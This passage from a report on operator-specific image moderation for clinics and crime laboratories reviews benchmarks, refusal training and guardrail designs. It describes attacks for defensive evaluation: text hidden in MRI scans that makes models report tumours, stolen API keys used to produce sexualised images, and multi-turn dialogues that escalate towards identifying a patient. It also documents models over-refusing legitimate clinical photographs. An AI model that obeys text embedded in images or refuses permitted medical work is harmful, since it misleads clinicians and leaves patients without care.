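PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an advantage on the policies it had trained on, but it also had the best PSS on the Shift split, 70.4 against Gemini's 55.9. Its accuracy on that split was lower than Gemini's (69.9% against 78.3%) because of a single bank policy that accepts only identity documents and bank cards. All of that policy's 150 instances appear to call for a block. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 23 of them right and Gemini got 138. Without these instances, PolicyShiftGuard-7B would also have had the higher accuracy, about 80% against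 76%.

The failure did not affect the PSS, because the Shift split has no other privacy policy to pair with this one. A clinic that accepts only photographs of skin should therefore test the model on irrelevant pictures separately.

Errors in the labels also limit the score. Reviewers judged 95% of the labels reasonable. If the other 5% are wrong and spread evenly across the pairs, about a tenth of the pairs contain a wrong label, and a perfect model would score around 90. People who saw only the images and policies answered 88% of the Adaptive instances and 90% of the Shift instances correctly, but the team reports no PSS for them.

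### Only 66 instances use the medical policy

The medical nudity policy appears only in the Shift split and is the only nudity policy there, so no image in that split can have a policy flip for nudity. A high PSS therefore doesn't show whether a model would block a photograph on a social platform but allow it in a clinic, which is what a dermatology service most needs to know.

The paper's appendix does give accuracy by category:

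| Accuracy on nudity | Adaptive split, 386 instances | Medical policy, 66 instances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.0% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 89.4% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 93.3% | 95.5% |

The results under the medical policy are less encouraging than they look, because the best belong to Qwen3.5-2B, which didn't correctly block a single image in the whole Shift split. Nearly all 66 instances must therefore call for a pass, so the column mostly measures false blocks. GPT-5.4 made 4 errors, Gemini 7 and Claude 8, but these differences could easily be chance in so small a sample.

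Few of the 66 instances may be medical images. The policy also allows swimwear and sumo wrestling, and Song and colleagues don't report how many of the images show a patient or an anatomical chart.

The scores of a model that passed almost everything suggest that about five in six of the 386 nudity instances in the Adaptive split call for a block. GPT-5.4 got 189 of the 386 wrong. At most about 70 of those errors can be false blocks, so at least about 120 were false passes. The same arithmetic gives at least 100 false passes each for Claude and Gemini. The commercial models' main fault was passing nudity that a policy forbade, such as swimwear under the family standard, which is a more serious problem for a children's platform than for a hospital.

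### Tests of newer models

No PSS appears to be available for later models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The nearest evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Majumdar, Paul and colleagues. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 on posts from the social network Bluesky, using Bluesky's rules. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, human annotators judged 27 harmful. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 other posts. GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35.

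When the models received each rule's scope and exceptions as well as a short definition, they flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed better with the annotators. Llama Guard was the exception. Its F1 was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it came from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap, so a hospital can't assume that a guardrail model will use a policy just because it accepts one as input.

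When Majumdar and colleagues asked the open model gemma4 to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, it cited only half of the 177 rules. An ordinary sample of posts may therefore leave many rules untested. The study also used one policy throughout, so it contains no policy flips.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, varies the policy by pairing each benchmark sample with rules that match it and rules that don't. The SingGuard guardrail model was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. These accuracies count each answer separately. If each sample has one matching and one non-matching policy, a model with 74% accuracy could get both answers right on anywhere from 48% to 74% of the samples.

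Models have similar trouble when the request changes rather than the policy. *GuardianBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that act in the physical world, presents the same scene with a safe instruction and an unsafe one. Thirteen models averaged 88.1% on the safe instructions and 30.1% on the unsafe ones, mostly because they approved both. This matters for a crime laboratory, whose policy may allow a model to describe a face but not to name the person.

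A tester can also change the image. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to remove the harmful detail from about 60 pictures, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled both versions under five policies. Llama Guard scored 100 under the most permissive policy, which allows every picture, and 0 under three of the others because it never correctly blocked anything. GLM-4V-9B, an open general model, scored 0 under the most permissive policy and 73 under the strictest, where blocking everything would have scored about 74.

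### DUAL-Bench and harmful text

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) seems closer to clinical and forensic work because it measures how models respond to a harmless request about a harmful image. Ren, Nakov and Naseem gave 18 models the request "Describe the image" and checked for what they call safe completion, a useful description that warns of the danger without passing on harmful details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this for 12.9% of the harmful images.

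Those images contain written instructions, such as a question about how to make a bomb. They show no wounds or bodies, so the results can't predict how a model would handle an autopsy photograph.

The low scores also don't mean that the models refused. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful images, while GPT-4.1 refused 70.4%. When the text was harmless, 17 of the 18 models refused less than 2% of the time. GPT-5 usually described the harmful images with no warning, which a pathologist would probably prefer, since a description of a wound doesn't need one.

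The labels in DUAL-Bench also overlap. The human baseline scored 100% for safe completion and 100% for refusal, so a careful, useful answer could evidently count as both. A hospital that copied this scheme might record good answers as refusals.

### A test plan for a hospital or laboratory

The model card for PolicyShiftGuard warns that the model may fail on policies and kinds of image outside its benchmark. Any hospital or crime laboratory is in that position with any model until it has run its own test, which could have these parts:

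| Part | Test material | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flips | The same picture under the local policy and a public one | Pairs with both answers right |
| Image pairs | A permitted picture and a near-copy with one forbidden detail | Pairs with both answers right |
| False blocks | Ordinary work pictures, grouped by body site and skin tone | Pictures without a usable answer |
| False passes | Forbidden pictures, and forbidden requests about permitted ones | Forbidden answers |
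| Repeat runs | The whole set again after every update | Pictures whose result changed |

The first two parts need at least one pair for every exemption in the policy. A clinic can submit the same rash photograph twice, once as a referral and once as a public upload. A laboratory can keep the picture and policy the same but change the request from describing the wounds to naming the victim.

To measure false blocks, the hospital should test photographs of genitals, breasts and buttocks, with forearms for comparison, and report the rate for each separately. Most referrals would show arms, legs or faces, so an average over all of them could hide a filter that rejects every genital photograph. The hospital should also report results by skin tone, because a classifier can work less well for some groups, as OpenAI's CSAM classifier did on images tagged as showing Black children.

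For each picture, the tester should record whether a filter blocked it, the model refused, the model answered evasively or the server failed. Clinicians should check a good share of these labels. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, two automated judges disagreed in 4.7% of cases about whether an answer was a refusal, which is too often for measuring a false-block rate of about 5%.

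**False passes.** Forbidden cases will be rare in a clinic's normal traffic, so the tester has to add them. They could include licensed photographs of nude adults with no clinical purpose, as well as requests to sexualise or identify a patient. Nobody should add child abuse images. The developer of the approved CSAM classifier has to test that part of the system under its own legal arrangements.

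If a model makes no errors on *n* pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Finding no false blocks in 100 pictures therefore rules out false-block rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 300 pictures. To compare groups, the hospital needs more pictures, about 435 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-block rates of 5% and 10%.

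A workable set might have four body sites and three groups of skin tone, with 100 pictures for each combination, or 1,200 in all. That gives 400 per skin-tone group, nearly enough for the comparison above. On their own, the 100 genital photographs of patients with dark skin could reveal only a large problem. Each picture should come from a different patient, because more photographs of the same rash add little information.

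Evaluators need to repeat tests because results can go out of date within months. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a safety advantage for content in images that was present in early 2026 but gone by August. The paper describes this change as consistent with updates by the providers.

Using the same pictures each time makes changes easier to detect. Suppose a model wrongly blocks 10 of 400 pictures before an update and 20 afterwards. If the two tests used different pictures, the difference could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). But if they used the same pictures, and 12 newly fail while 2 newly pass, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 77 tries. The tester should also run the set twice before any update, since a model may not give identical answers even at its most predictable setting.

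A change in false blocks means little without the change in false passes. The blank-image study separates the two effects of an update with signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

- *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart.
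- *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) is its refusal threshold, which is lower when the model refuses more of everything.

Attaching a blank image to Qwen3-VL-2B's requests raised its refusals of harmful requests from 90.1% to 96.8%, and of harmless ones from 40.0% to 74.1%. Its threshold for refusing fell sharply, and its *d′* fell from about 1.5 to 1.2, so the model became stricter and slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 model settings in the study, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. A hospital therefore can't rely on a text-only test, even to find out whether its model has become more or less cautious.

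## Training a model to follow changing policies

A hospital that finds its model blocking legitimate referrals can rewrite the policy, but this helps only if the model follows the new version. Most of the models in the last section often gave the same answer whichever policy they received. Much of this comes from how developers train refusals and guardrail models, and several teams have tried other training methods.

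### Why safety training overreaches

Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful pictures, so a vision-language model's refusals mostly come from the language model inside it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, examined how those refusals carry over to images. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team averaged the activations for harmful text requests that a model refused, then subtracted the average for harmless requests that it answered to get a "refusal direction". The model should be closer to refusing prompts whose activations lie further along this direction.

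In Google's open model Gemma 3, safe and unsafe pictures both lay far along this direction. The open models Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 separated safe from unsafe pictures only slightly better. Something common to all pictures seems to push a model towards refusal.

The push is normally too weak to cause many refusals, and five unmodified models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. But when D'Incà and colleagues strengthened refusals by moving the activations further along the direction, the open model Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures in one test. They reduced this by averaging the activations for plain, randomly coloured images and subtracting that average before the move. Molmo2 then refused 7.3% of safe pictures and 68.1% of unsafe ones. Before any intervention, it had refused 0.2% of unsafe ones.

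The experiment suggests that if a provider made a model more cautious and checked the result only with text, the model might become more likely to refuse any picture, including an X-ray. It doesn't explain the refusals that clinicians meet today. The correction also treats safety as a property of the picture, so it can't allow a wound photograph in a clinic and block it elsewhere.

A refusal can also depend too much on particular words. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) used only text to train a model to refuse an unsafe visual concept. The model refused to generate images of the concept when prompted with its common name, but complied when prompted with an unrelated expression for it. The experiment tested only image generation, but if reading images works similarly, a model trained to refuse might reject a dermatologist's request because it contains the word "genital"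 and comply with an abuser's request written in slang.

The text of harmless requests about pictures also seems to cause many of the refusals. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replaced every picture in a set of such requests with a blank one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate rose only from 5.0% to 6.4%. In the experiments described earlier, other models reacted strongly to a harmful or even a blank picture, so developers have to test each model before deciding whether to work on its response to text or to pictures.

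Training on a single policy causes more basic failures. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a policy that allows everything, and it then allowed every image under four stricter policies too. The guardrail model QwenGuard had lost much of its ability to do anything except assess safety. When the team showed it a picture of a street and asked how many cars were coming, with three answers to choose from, it wrote a safety assessment instead.

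### Shuffled policies and matched pairs

Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftGuard's training so that the model can't succeed without reading the policy. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, an open general model, in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The model takes an image and a set of seven policies, as in their benchmark, and outputs "false" if the image passes, or "true" and the number of a violated category if it doesn't.

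The first stage uses 3,000 examples, and the correct answer to half of them is to block. The team shuffles the policies' order, names and category numbers, and changes the correct answer to match. Without shuffling, the model could learn that the nudity policy comes first and is usually strict, and stop reading it. If nudity is category 01 in one example and category 05 in the next, the model has to find the nudity policy in the text to give the right number.

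The second stage uses 1,908 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same image, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other has a policy that allows it. For instance, a swimsuit photograph appears once with the museum policy, which blocks swimwear, and once with the dating-app policy, which allows it. Many of the policies in these pairs appear only in this stage.

During training, the model's parameters change so as to reduce a penalty, called the loss. If *s* is the model's score for the answer "block" and *m* is a chosen margin, the pair loss is:

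max(0, *m* − [*s*(block policy) − *s*(pass policy)])

The loss is zero once the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the passing policy by at least *m*. In the table, *m* is 1 and the scores are invented. The last column assumes the model blocks an image when the score is above zero.

| Score under museum policy | Score under dating-app policy | Gap | Pair loss | Decisions on the swimsuit photograph |
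|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Block under both |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | Block under both |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | Block for the museum, pass for the dating app |

The bottom two rows have the same pair loss, but only the last has the right decisions. The pair loss makes the model respond to the change of policy but doesn't set the boundary between blocking and passing, so Song and colleagues add a loss that checks whether each answer is right by itself. Two further terms train the exact wording of the answer and the category number.

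The training takes little computing. A typical first-stage run lasted 1.7 hours on four A100 graphics processors, and the second stage took 41 minutes for the 7B model. A hospital repeating the training with its own policies would probably spend far more on preparing the images than on computing.

### What each part of the training adds

To find out what each part contributes, the team removed one part at a time and measured the average F1 over familiar and new policies.

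| Version | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage without shuffling | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| First stage with shuffling | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Both stages, without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Both stages, with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |
| First stage with written reasoning | 61.5 | 64.0 |
| Second stage with written reasoning | 61.1 | 64.6 |

The 7B model scores 17.7 points lower when trained without the pair loss. Its score is also 13.7 points lower than after the first stage, so training on the extra examples without the pair loss made the model worse.

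However, the complete second stage adds only 4.0 points to the 7B model and 0.9 to the 3B model. It mainly makes the 7B model better on new policies and worse on familiar ones. The Policy Shift Score (PSS), the measure of policy flips from the last section, rose from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies and fell from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar ones. A hospital that had included its policy in the training and expected to keep it for years might do better to stop after the first stage.

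Shuffling also had mixed results. It raised the 7B model's F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on new policies from 67.2 to 57.5. The finished model is therefore only about 3 points better at policy flips under new policies than a model given ordinary fine-tuning without shuffling, though its F1 is 11.2 points higher.

Written reasoning lowered F1 at both stages. The first-stage comparison isolates its effect better, because both versions used the same images and labels. In the second stage, the reasoning version also replaced the pair loss with reinforcement learning, so reasoning may not account for the whole 12.3-point difference. Reasoning did help the untrained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in the last section, so it may be useful mainly to models that haven't been trained on the task. Without written reasoning, a clinician whose picture PolicyShiftGuard blocks learns only the category, not the reason.

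These results don't show that the training helps a hospital, because the untrained 7B model was already right on about 60 of 66 pictures under the medical nudity policy, and the fully trained model was right on 63. The failure on the bank policy may be more useful to a clinic. That policy lists what it allows, and the model may never have learned to apply such a list because every privacy policy in its training lists things to block. A dermatology service that accepts only photographs of skin should therefore include several lists of allowed content in its training examples.

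### Rewarding verdicts and editing pictures

Piao and colleagues focus more on teaching the model to recognise what a picture shows. Their model, SafeGuard-VL, also starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and takes an image and a written policy. The first training stage uses about 100,000 harmful images from the internet. Qwen2.5-VL writes a caption for each image but usually leaves out the worst details, so a more permissive model, Gemma, adds them. SafeGuard-VL then learns to write the fuller captions, without yet judging whether an image is allowed.

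The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model reads a policy, judges an image against it, and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label for that image and policy.

The team also trained versions with only the second stage. For one of these, they edited each harmful training image into a harmless near-copy to train on, using the method behind their benchmark, SafeEditBench. The table compares these versions with the untrained model and two other guardrails. UnsafeBench, a collection of real and AI-generated images, tests one fixed policy, while SafeEditBench tests five. The general score averages four tests of ordinary visual questions.

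| Model | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, both stages | 72.2 | – | 53.1 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second stage only | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |
| The same, trained on edited pictures | – | 49.4 | – |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 64.1 | 61.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the score under the fixed policy by about 21 points without harming general ability, but the model did slightly worse under changing policies than it had before training. QwenGuard, which learned from the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, did far worse on both SafeEditBench and the general tests. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to avoid much of the damage of single-policy training, but it doesn't teach the model to follow a new policy.

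Training on edited pictures raised SafeGuard-VL's score to 49.4, less than a point above the untrained model. The benchmark has only about 60 pairs of pictures, so that difference could easily be chance. PolicyShiftGuard, which was trained by keeping the picture and changing the policy, gained 13 points on the same test. Its approach looks more effective, although the two training methods differ in other ways and the PolicyShiftGuard result comes from its own developers.

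The captioning stage may be the most useful part for forensic work because it trains the model to include wounds in its descriptions, which a pathologist needs. Full captions also raised the first-stage model's score on UnsafeBench from 53.2 to 67.0. But because Gemma's task is to add harmful details, it may add some that aren't in the picture. A pathologist would have to check the captions before anyone trained a forensic model on them.

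### Precedents and written examples

Retraining a model is slow if policies change every month. In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) had a model use earlier decisions as a guide instead. They needed only 16 labelled images per policy.

To build the collection of precedents, the model writes a caption for each image, decides whether the image breaks the policy and gives its reason. If the decision matches the label, the caption, decision and reason become a precedent. If it doesn't, the model criticises its own caption, rewrites it and tries again. For a new image, the system finds the precedent with the most similar image and adds that precedent's policy and reason to the prompt.

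With precedents, GPT-4o's F1 on UnsafeBench rose from 0.584 to 0.726. In another test, models trained on ten kinds of harmful content were given 16 images of an eleventh. An open model with precedents reached an F1 of 0.659, compared with 0.492 for LlavaGuard. It found 65% of the forbidden images, compared with LlavaGuard's 36%, but only 67% of the images it blocked were forbidden, compared with 78% for LlavaGuard. A platform worried about missing new kinds of abuse might accept this tradeoff more readily than a clinic would.

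The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The system chooses a precedent by the picture alone, so the closest match to a clinical photograph of genitals may be pornography. A provider would have to keep each operator's precedents separate, or the model could judge a hospital's image by a social network's precedent. The collection also leaves out any image that the model still gets wrong on the second attempt, even though a precedent would help most with those images.

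*SafeVision* further reduces the need for images. Its guardrail model can take on a new category from only a written definition and a few written examples. Given four written examples for each of eight new categories, including gambling, guns and bloody images, the model did about as well as large general models and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3.

To build the training dataset, a classifier searches LAION-400M, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, for images that are likely to be harmful. An image enters the dataset only if four vision-language models all assign it the same category. Each image comes with six different questions and answers, so that the model being trained doesn't learn a single fixed response. After each round of training, GPT-4o analyzes the errors and extends the policy if it finds content that the policy doesn't cover. A weighted vote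 of models also removes doubtful images. A final stage gives the words of the verdict more weight than the words of the explanation.

The finished 8B model returns a label alone in 0.065 seconds, or a label with an explanation in about 0.3 seconds. It was right 92.0% of the time on the project's own main benchmark, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, which another team built, its lead was only about one point.

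The 2B model kept using its old categories even when given new definitions, so an operator who picks it for speed may be unable to change the policy. The 8B model also got worse when given more than about four examples. A hospital copying the method would need to change the training too. The unanimous vote probably removes pictures whose status is debatable, including many clinical photographs, and a hospital presumably wouldn't want GPT-4o to extend its policy without a person's approval.

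### Subtracting a neutral image

Liu and colleagues' method, SafeCoDe, adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, without changing its parameters. A language model gives every possible next word a score and tends to choose words with high scores. SafeCoDe calculates these scores twice, once with the real image and once with a copy blurred by random noise, then subtracts a fraction α of the second set from the first. This makes the model more likely to choose words that depend on the image rather than on the question alone.

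In an example with invented scores, α is 0.5 and the model is choosing the first word of its answer.

| First word | Score with real image | Score with noisy image | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Sorry" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| "The" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With the subtraction, the model begins a description instead of starting with "Sorry" and probably refusing. The coloured images in the refusal-direction experiment serve much the same purpose, since both methods estimate what a model would do without the picture's content and subtract that estimate.

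SafeCoDe also uses a second model to judge whether the request is safe given the picture. It raises the scores of words that begin a refusal if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". It does this only for about the first five words or word fragments of the response, because these largely determine whether the response is a refusal.

The method cut Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate on harmless requests with pictures that may look risky from 23.7% to 6.3%. The subtraction alone cut it to 6.7%. The method also caught 37.0% of the chat requests that a picture makes dangerous, up from 12.8%, but it still missed most of them. When Qwen3-VL-32B acted as its own judge, it refused 7.7% of the harmless requests, so a hospital might not have to send its pictures to an outside judge.

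SafeCoDe adds 15% to 24% to the running time. It also needs the model's scores for every possible next word, so it can be used only on open models or by the providers of closed ones. A bigger weakness here is that it takes no policy from the operator. Operators could presumably give its judge a policy, so that a wound photograph counted as safe in a forensic laboratory and unsafe in a children's app, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

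### Where to put the policy

An operator can apply its policy in broadly three ways. It can pair a general model with a guardrail that reads the policy, use a general model trained to follow operators' policies, or use a separate specialist model for the work.

Running a guardrail beside a general model is the easiest design to build and check. One such guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, takes about 0.16 seconds per decision. An operator can test, replace or retrain the guardrail without changing the main model, so it also works beside a closed model, whose parameters the operator can't change.

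A guardrail can't stop another model from refusing. Suppose a general model refuses 20% of a clinic's genital photographs and the filter in front of it blocks 30%. If the two act independently, the clinician gets no answer for 44% of the photographs. Replacing the filter with a guardrail that wrongly blocks only 2% reduces that to about 22%, nearly all of it due to the model's own refusals. If the provider doesn't let the operator remove the old filter, adding the guardrail can only increase the share that goes unanswered. PolicyShiftGuard also judges the image without the user's question, so it can't distinguish a request to describe a wound from a request to name the victim.

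A general model that follows the operator's policy removes both limits, because the same model reads the policy and the question and decides whether to refuse. Matched pairs should suit this design well. A developer could train the model on the same photograph and question under two policies, a clinic's that calls for an answer and a public chatbot's that calls for a refusal. Other pairs could change only the question. The pair loss would then apply to the score for refusing.

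None of the methods above has been tried on a general assistant, and an operator usually couldn't train one alone, because the provider holds the model. Damage like QwenGuard's would also affect every user of a general model, and a model that learns to follow an operator's policy might follow one that breaks the fixed limits. Its training would therefore need many pairs of examples in which the policy changes but the correct answer is still a refusal.

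A hospital or laboratory can run a specialist model on its own computers, so no outside provider can refuse to process its pictures. PathChat's lead over GPT-4V suggests that specialist training can also improve the answers, but MedGemma's poor results on medical photographs show that it doesn't always. The owner has to collect the training images and keep the model up to date. It also has to add its own safeguards, because a capable model without refusals may help an employee identify or sexualise a patient.

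For most clinics, the second design seems the best goal, because the most capable models are general-purpose and recent versions already answer most clinical requests. Until providers offer it, a clinic can combine a clear statement of context with a replaceable guardrail, provided it can switch off the default filter. A crime laboratory has more reason to run an open or specialist model on its own computers, because providers are most likely to refuse its images and it needs a model that stays the same throughout a case. It could still put a policy-reading guardrail on the output to catch requests that fall outside the investigation.

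### Images that are private and distressing to label

Every design needs examples from the work, and hospitals and police can't collect them as freely as researchers collect web pictures. A patient who agreed to a photograph for treatment may not have agreed to its use in training a model. A face, a tattoo or a rare disease can identify someone even after the hospital removes the name. Forensic images may show victims who can no longer give permission.

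The methods differ enormously in how many pictures they need:

| Method | Images for training or for a new policy |
|---|---|
| SafeGuard-VL, first stage | About 100,000 harmful images |
| PolicyShiftGuard, second stage | 1,242 images, used in 1,908 pairs |
| Precedents | 16 labelled images per policy |
| SafeVision, new category | None, only written examples |
| SafeCoDe | None |

Each of those methods works with such small numbers only if the model can already recognise what the pictures show. Written examples can specify that a clinic allows photographs of ulcers, but they can't teach a model to recognise an ulcer if its developer filtered such pictures out of the original training data.

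Matched pairs make good use of scarce images because one picture can appear under several policies. At the rate in PolicyShiftGuard's training, 300 photographs used with patients' consent would give about 460 pairs. If staff record the visible facts separately from the decisions, a program can recalculate the decisions when the policy changes. This spares staff from looking at the picture again, unless the new policy depends on a fact they didn't record.

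Song and colleagues had three AI models record these facts, but a hospital can't simply copy that step. Sending photographs to an outside model may breach patients' privacy, and the model might refuse to label the pictures that most need it. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers avoids sending the photographs out, but clinicians would still have to check a sample of its answers, especially for genital and paediatric images.

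A hospital might also not need to store patients' pictures in its collection of precedents. The system searches with a list of numbers calculated from each picture, and the prompt contains only the precedent's text, so the hospital could keep the numbers and the text and delete its extra copy of the photograph. It should still protect both as patient data, because a caption can describe someone quite precisely.

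Models that also generate images carry a further risk. In a separate experiment, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models on 600 artificial portraits of invented people, each with a name. Given a name, the models drew a face with mostly the right hair, eyes and accessories. When asked for the same details in words, they did little better than guessing. A hospital would therefore have to test the pictures such a model generates as well as its descriptions of patients, or it could wrongly conclude that the model had not memorised a patient's photograph.

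AI-generated images avoid the problem of consent, and they make up 2,213 of the 2,863 images in one of SafeVision's two benchmarks. They may be good enough to teach a model to recognise a weapon, but a generated image of a skin disease could teach it something medically false, so a dermatologist would need to check each one. Images from the web carry other risks, and one research dataset built from them contained CSAM.

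Labelling also requires people to look at the worst pictures. The *SafeVision* team did all the manual labelling of their dataset themselves, in carefully paced sessions, and are considering whether to withhold the most sensitive categories. Song and colleagues let their reviewers skip any example that made them uncomfortable. This is decent, but the skipped pictures are probably the most severe, so it leaves the same kind of gap as a model that refuses gruesome film stills. A crime laboratory needs reliable labels for those pictures. It could ask forensic staff who have already examined them for a case to label them, which would at least avoid exposing anyone new.

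## Keeping a permission from being misused

Someone can still misuse a permission even when the provider has vetted the operator carefully and supplied a model that follows its policy. In July 2024, Microsoft's incident team found that someone had stolen a customer's API key, the code that identifies an account to an AI service, and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Their owners had left them exposed on a public platform.

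Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the network behind the thefts divided the work. Some members built the tools, others resold access at different prices, and their customers made the images. Identity checks on the account holders would not have helped, because they were genuine customers whose keys had been stolen.

A permission can also be misused without being stolen. An authorised user may begin using it for other tasks, text in an image may mislead the model, or a service approved for analysing photographs may turn out to edit them as well.

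### Users who leave the task

Operators usually limit a service by telling the model what its job is. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by giving models 21 jobs, each with a list of what to answer and what to refuse. The off-topic questions came from ordinary exams, so the job description was the only reason to refuse them.

Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B, three of the larger open models, failed to refuse about 12% of the plainly off-topic questions in English. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered about three-quarters of them. Mistral 24B answered almost none, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was meant to answer. When the researchers disguised the off-topic questions as relevant ones, Llama 3.3 refused only 4% and Mistral refused 76%. Adding prompts that pointed the model back to its instructions improved refusals by up to 41%.

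An instruction to keep to dermatology has to block both a dermatologist's harmless request for help with a recipe and an employee's request to work out who a patient is. Newer models may follow that instruction more reliably, but software that accepts only referred photographs and offers a fixed set of questions is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### Conversations that change purpose

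A question that is harmless by itself can be dangerous in the context of earlier messages. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,032 dialogues, each with three user turns, built around 752 everyday photographs and slightly altered versions of them.

In half of the design, the risk escalates during the dialogue. For example, the first two questions about a photograph of hikers near a cliff might be about who is standing where. The model should decline or redirect the third question if it shows an interest in causing a fall, but answer if it is about safety equipment. In the other half, the context switches because the user states a harmful aim at the start and then asks questions that would be innocent from anyone else. Every unsafe dialogue has a safe twin with the same picture and nearly the same questions, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

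The team tested 15 models, asking each to pick the user's purpose from four options. GPT-5-mini graded the models' replies from 1 to 5, for caution in the unsafe dialogues and for helpfulness in the safe ones. Each cell in the table below gives the escalation result first and the context-switch result second.

| | Harmful purpose recognised | Caution | Helpfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% / 94% | 3.40 / 4.50 | 3.82 / 4.15 |
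| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% / 96% | 4.32 / 4.00 | 3.45 / 2.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% / 88% | 2.45 / 2.85 | 3.55 / 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49% / 76% | 2.42 / 2.87 | 3.59 / 3.65 |

Nearly all the models recognised a harmful purpose more often when the user stated it at the start. Recognising the purpose didn't guarantee a suitable reply. GPT-4.1 identified 88% of the harmful purposes in the context-switch dialogues but scored only 2.85 for caution. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most cautious model under escalation, but it was much less helpful than GPT-5.2 in the safe context-switch dialogues.

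Liu and colleagues also tried five defences on Qwen3-VL-8B. One, a defensive instruction added to the prompt, raised caution from 2.42 to 3.74 in the escalation dialogues and left helpfulness almost unchanged. It also raised caution in the context-switch dialogues, but the share of harmful purposes the model recognised fell from 76% to 54%. No defence improved recognition, caution and helpfulness together in both kinds of dialogue.

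The benchmark contains no clinical scenarios, and providers have since released newer models, so the scores can't predict how often a dermatology assistant would go wrong. The escalation design still fits clinical work. Questions about a rash and then a tattoo beside it are routine, but a third question about who might have that tattoo is an attempt to identify the patient. A filter that reads one message at a time may miss the connection between the last question and the photograph. Starting a new conversation for every referral makes gradual escalation harder, but a user could still spread the questions over several referrals, so the operator also needs to compare requests from the same account.

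### Writing inside the picture

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain MRI scans showed a tumour, making 27,000 requests across 600 studies. On unaltered scans, median accuracy was 69%. Median sensitivity (the share of tumours found) was 79%, and median specificity (the share of tumour-free scans correctly cleared) was 59%.

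The researchers then placed a visible radiology report in the image. All ten models reported a tumour in every tumour-free scan, so specificity fell to zero. When the text was too faint for a human reader to notice, median accuracy was 43% and the models raised false alarms in 84% of tumour-free scans. Defensive instructions cut that rate to 67%, but three models still raised a false alarm in every tumour-free scan.

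None of the ten models had been validated for clinical diagnosis, and they read clean scans poorly, which might have made them rely more on any text in the image. But an earlier study of pathology slides suggests that better vision doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues tested three models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified the mutation type of thyroid cancers 93% of the time from unlabelled slides, but never when a false handwritten label lay beside the tissue. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

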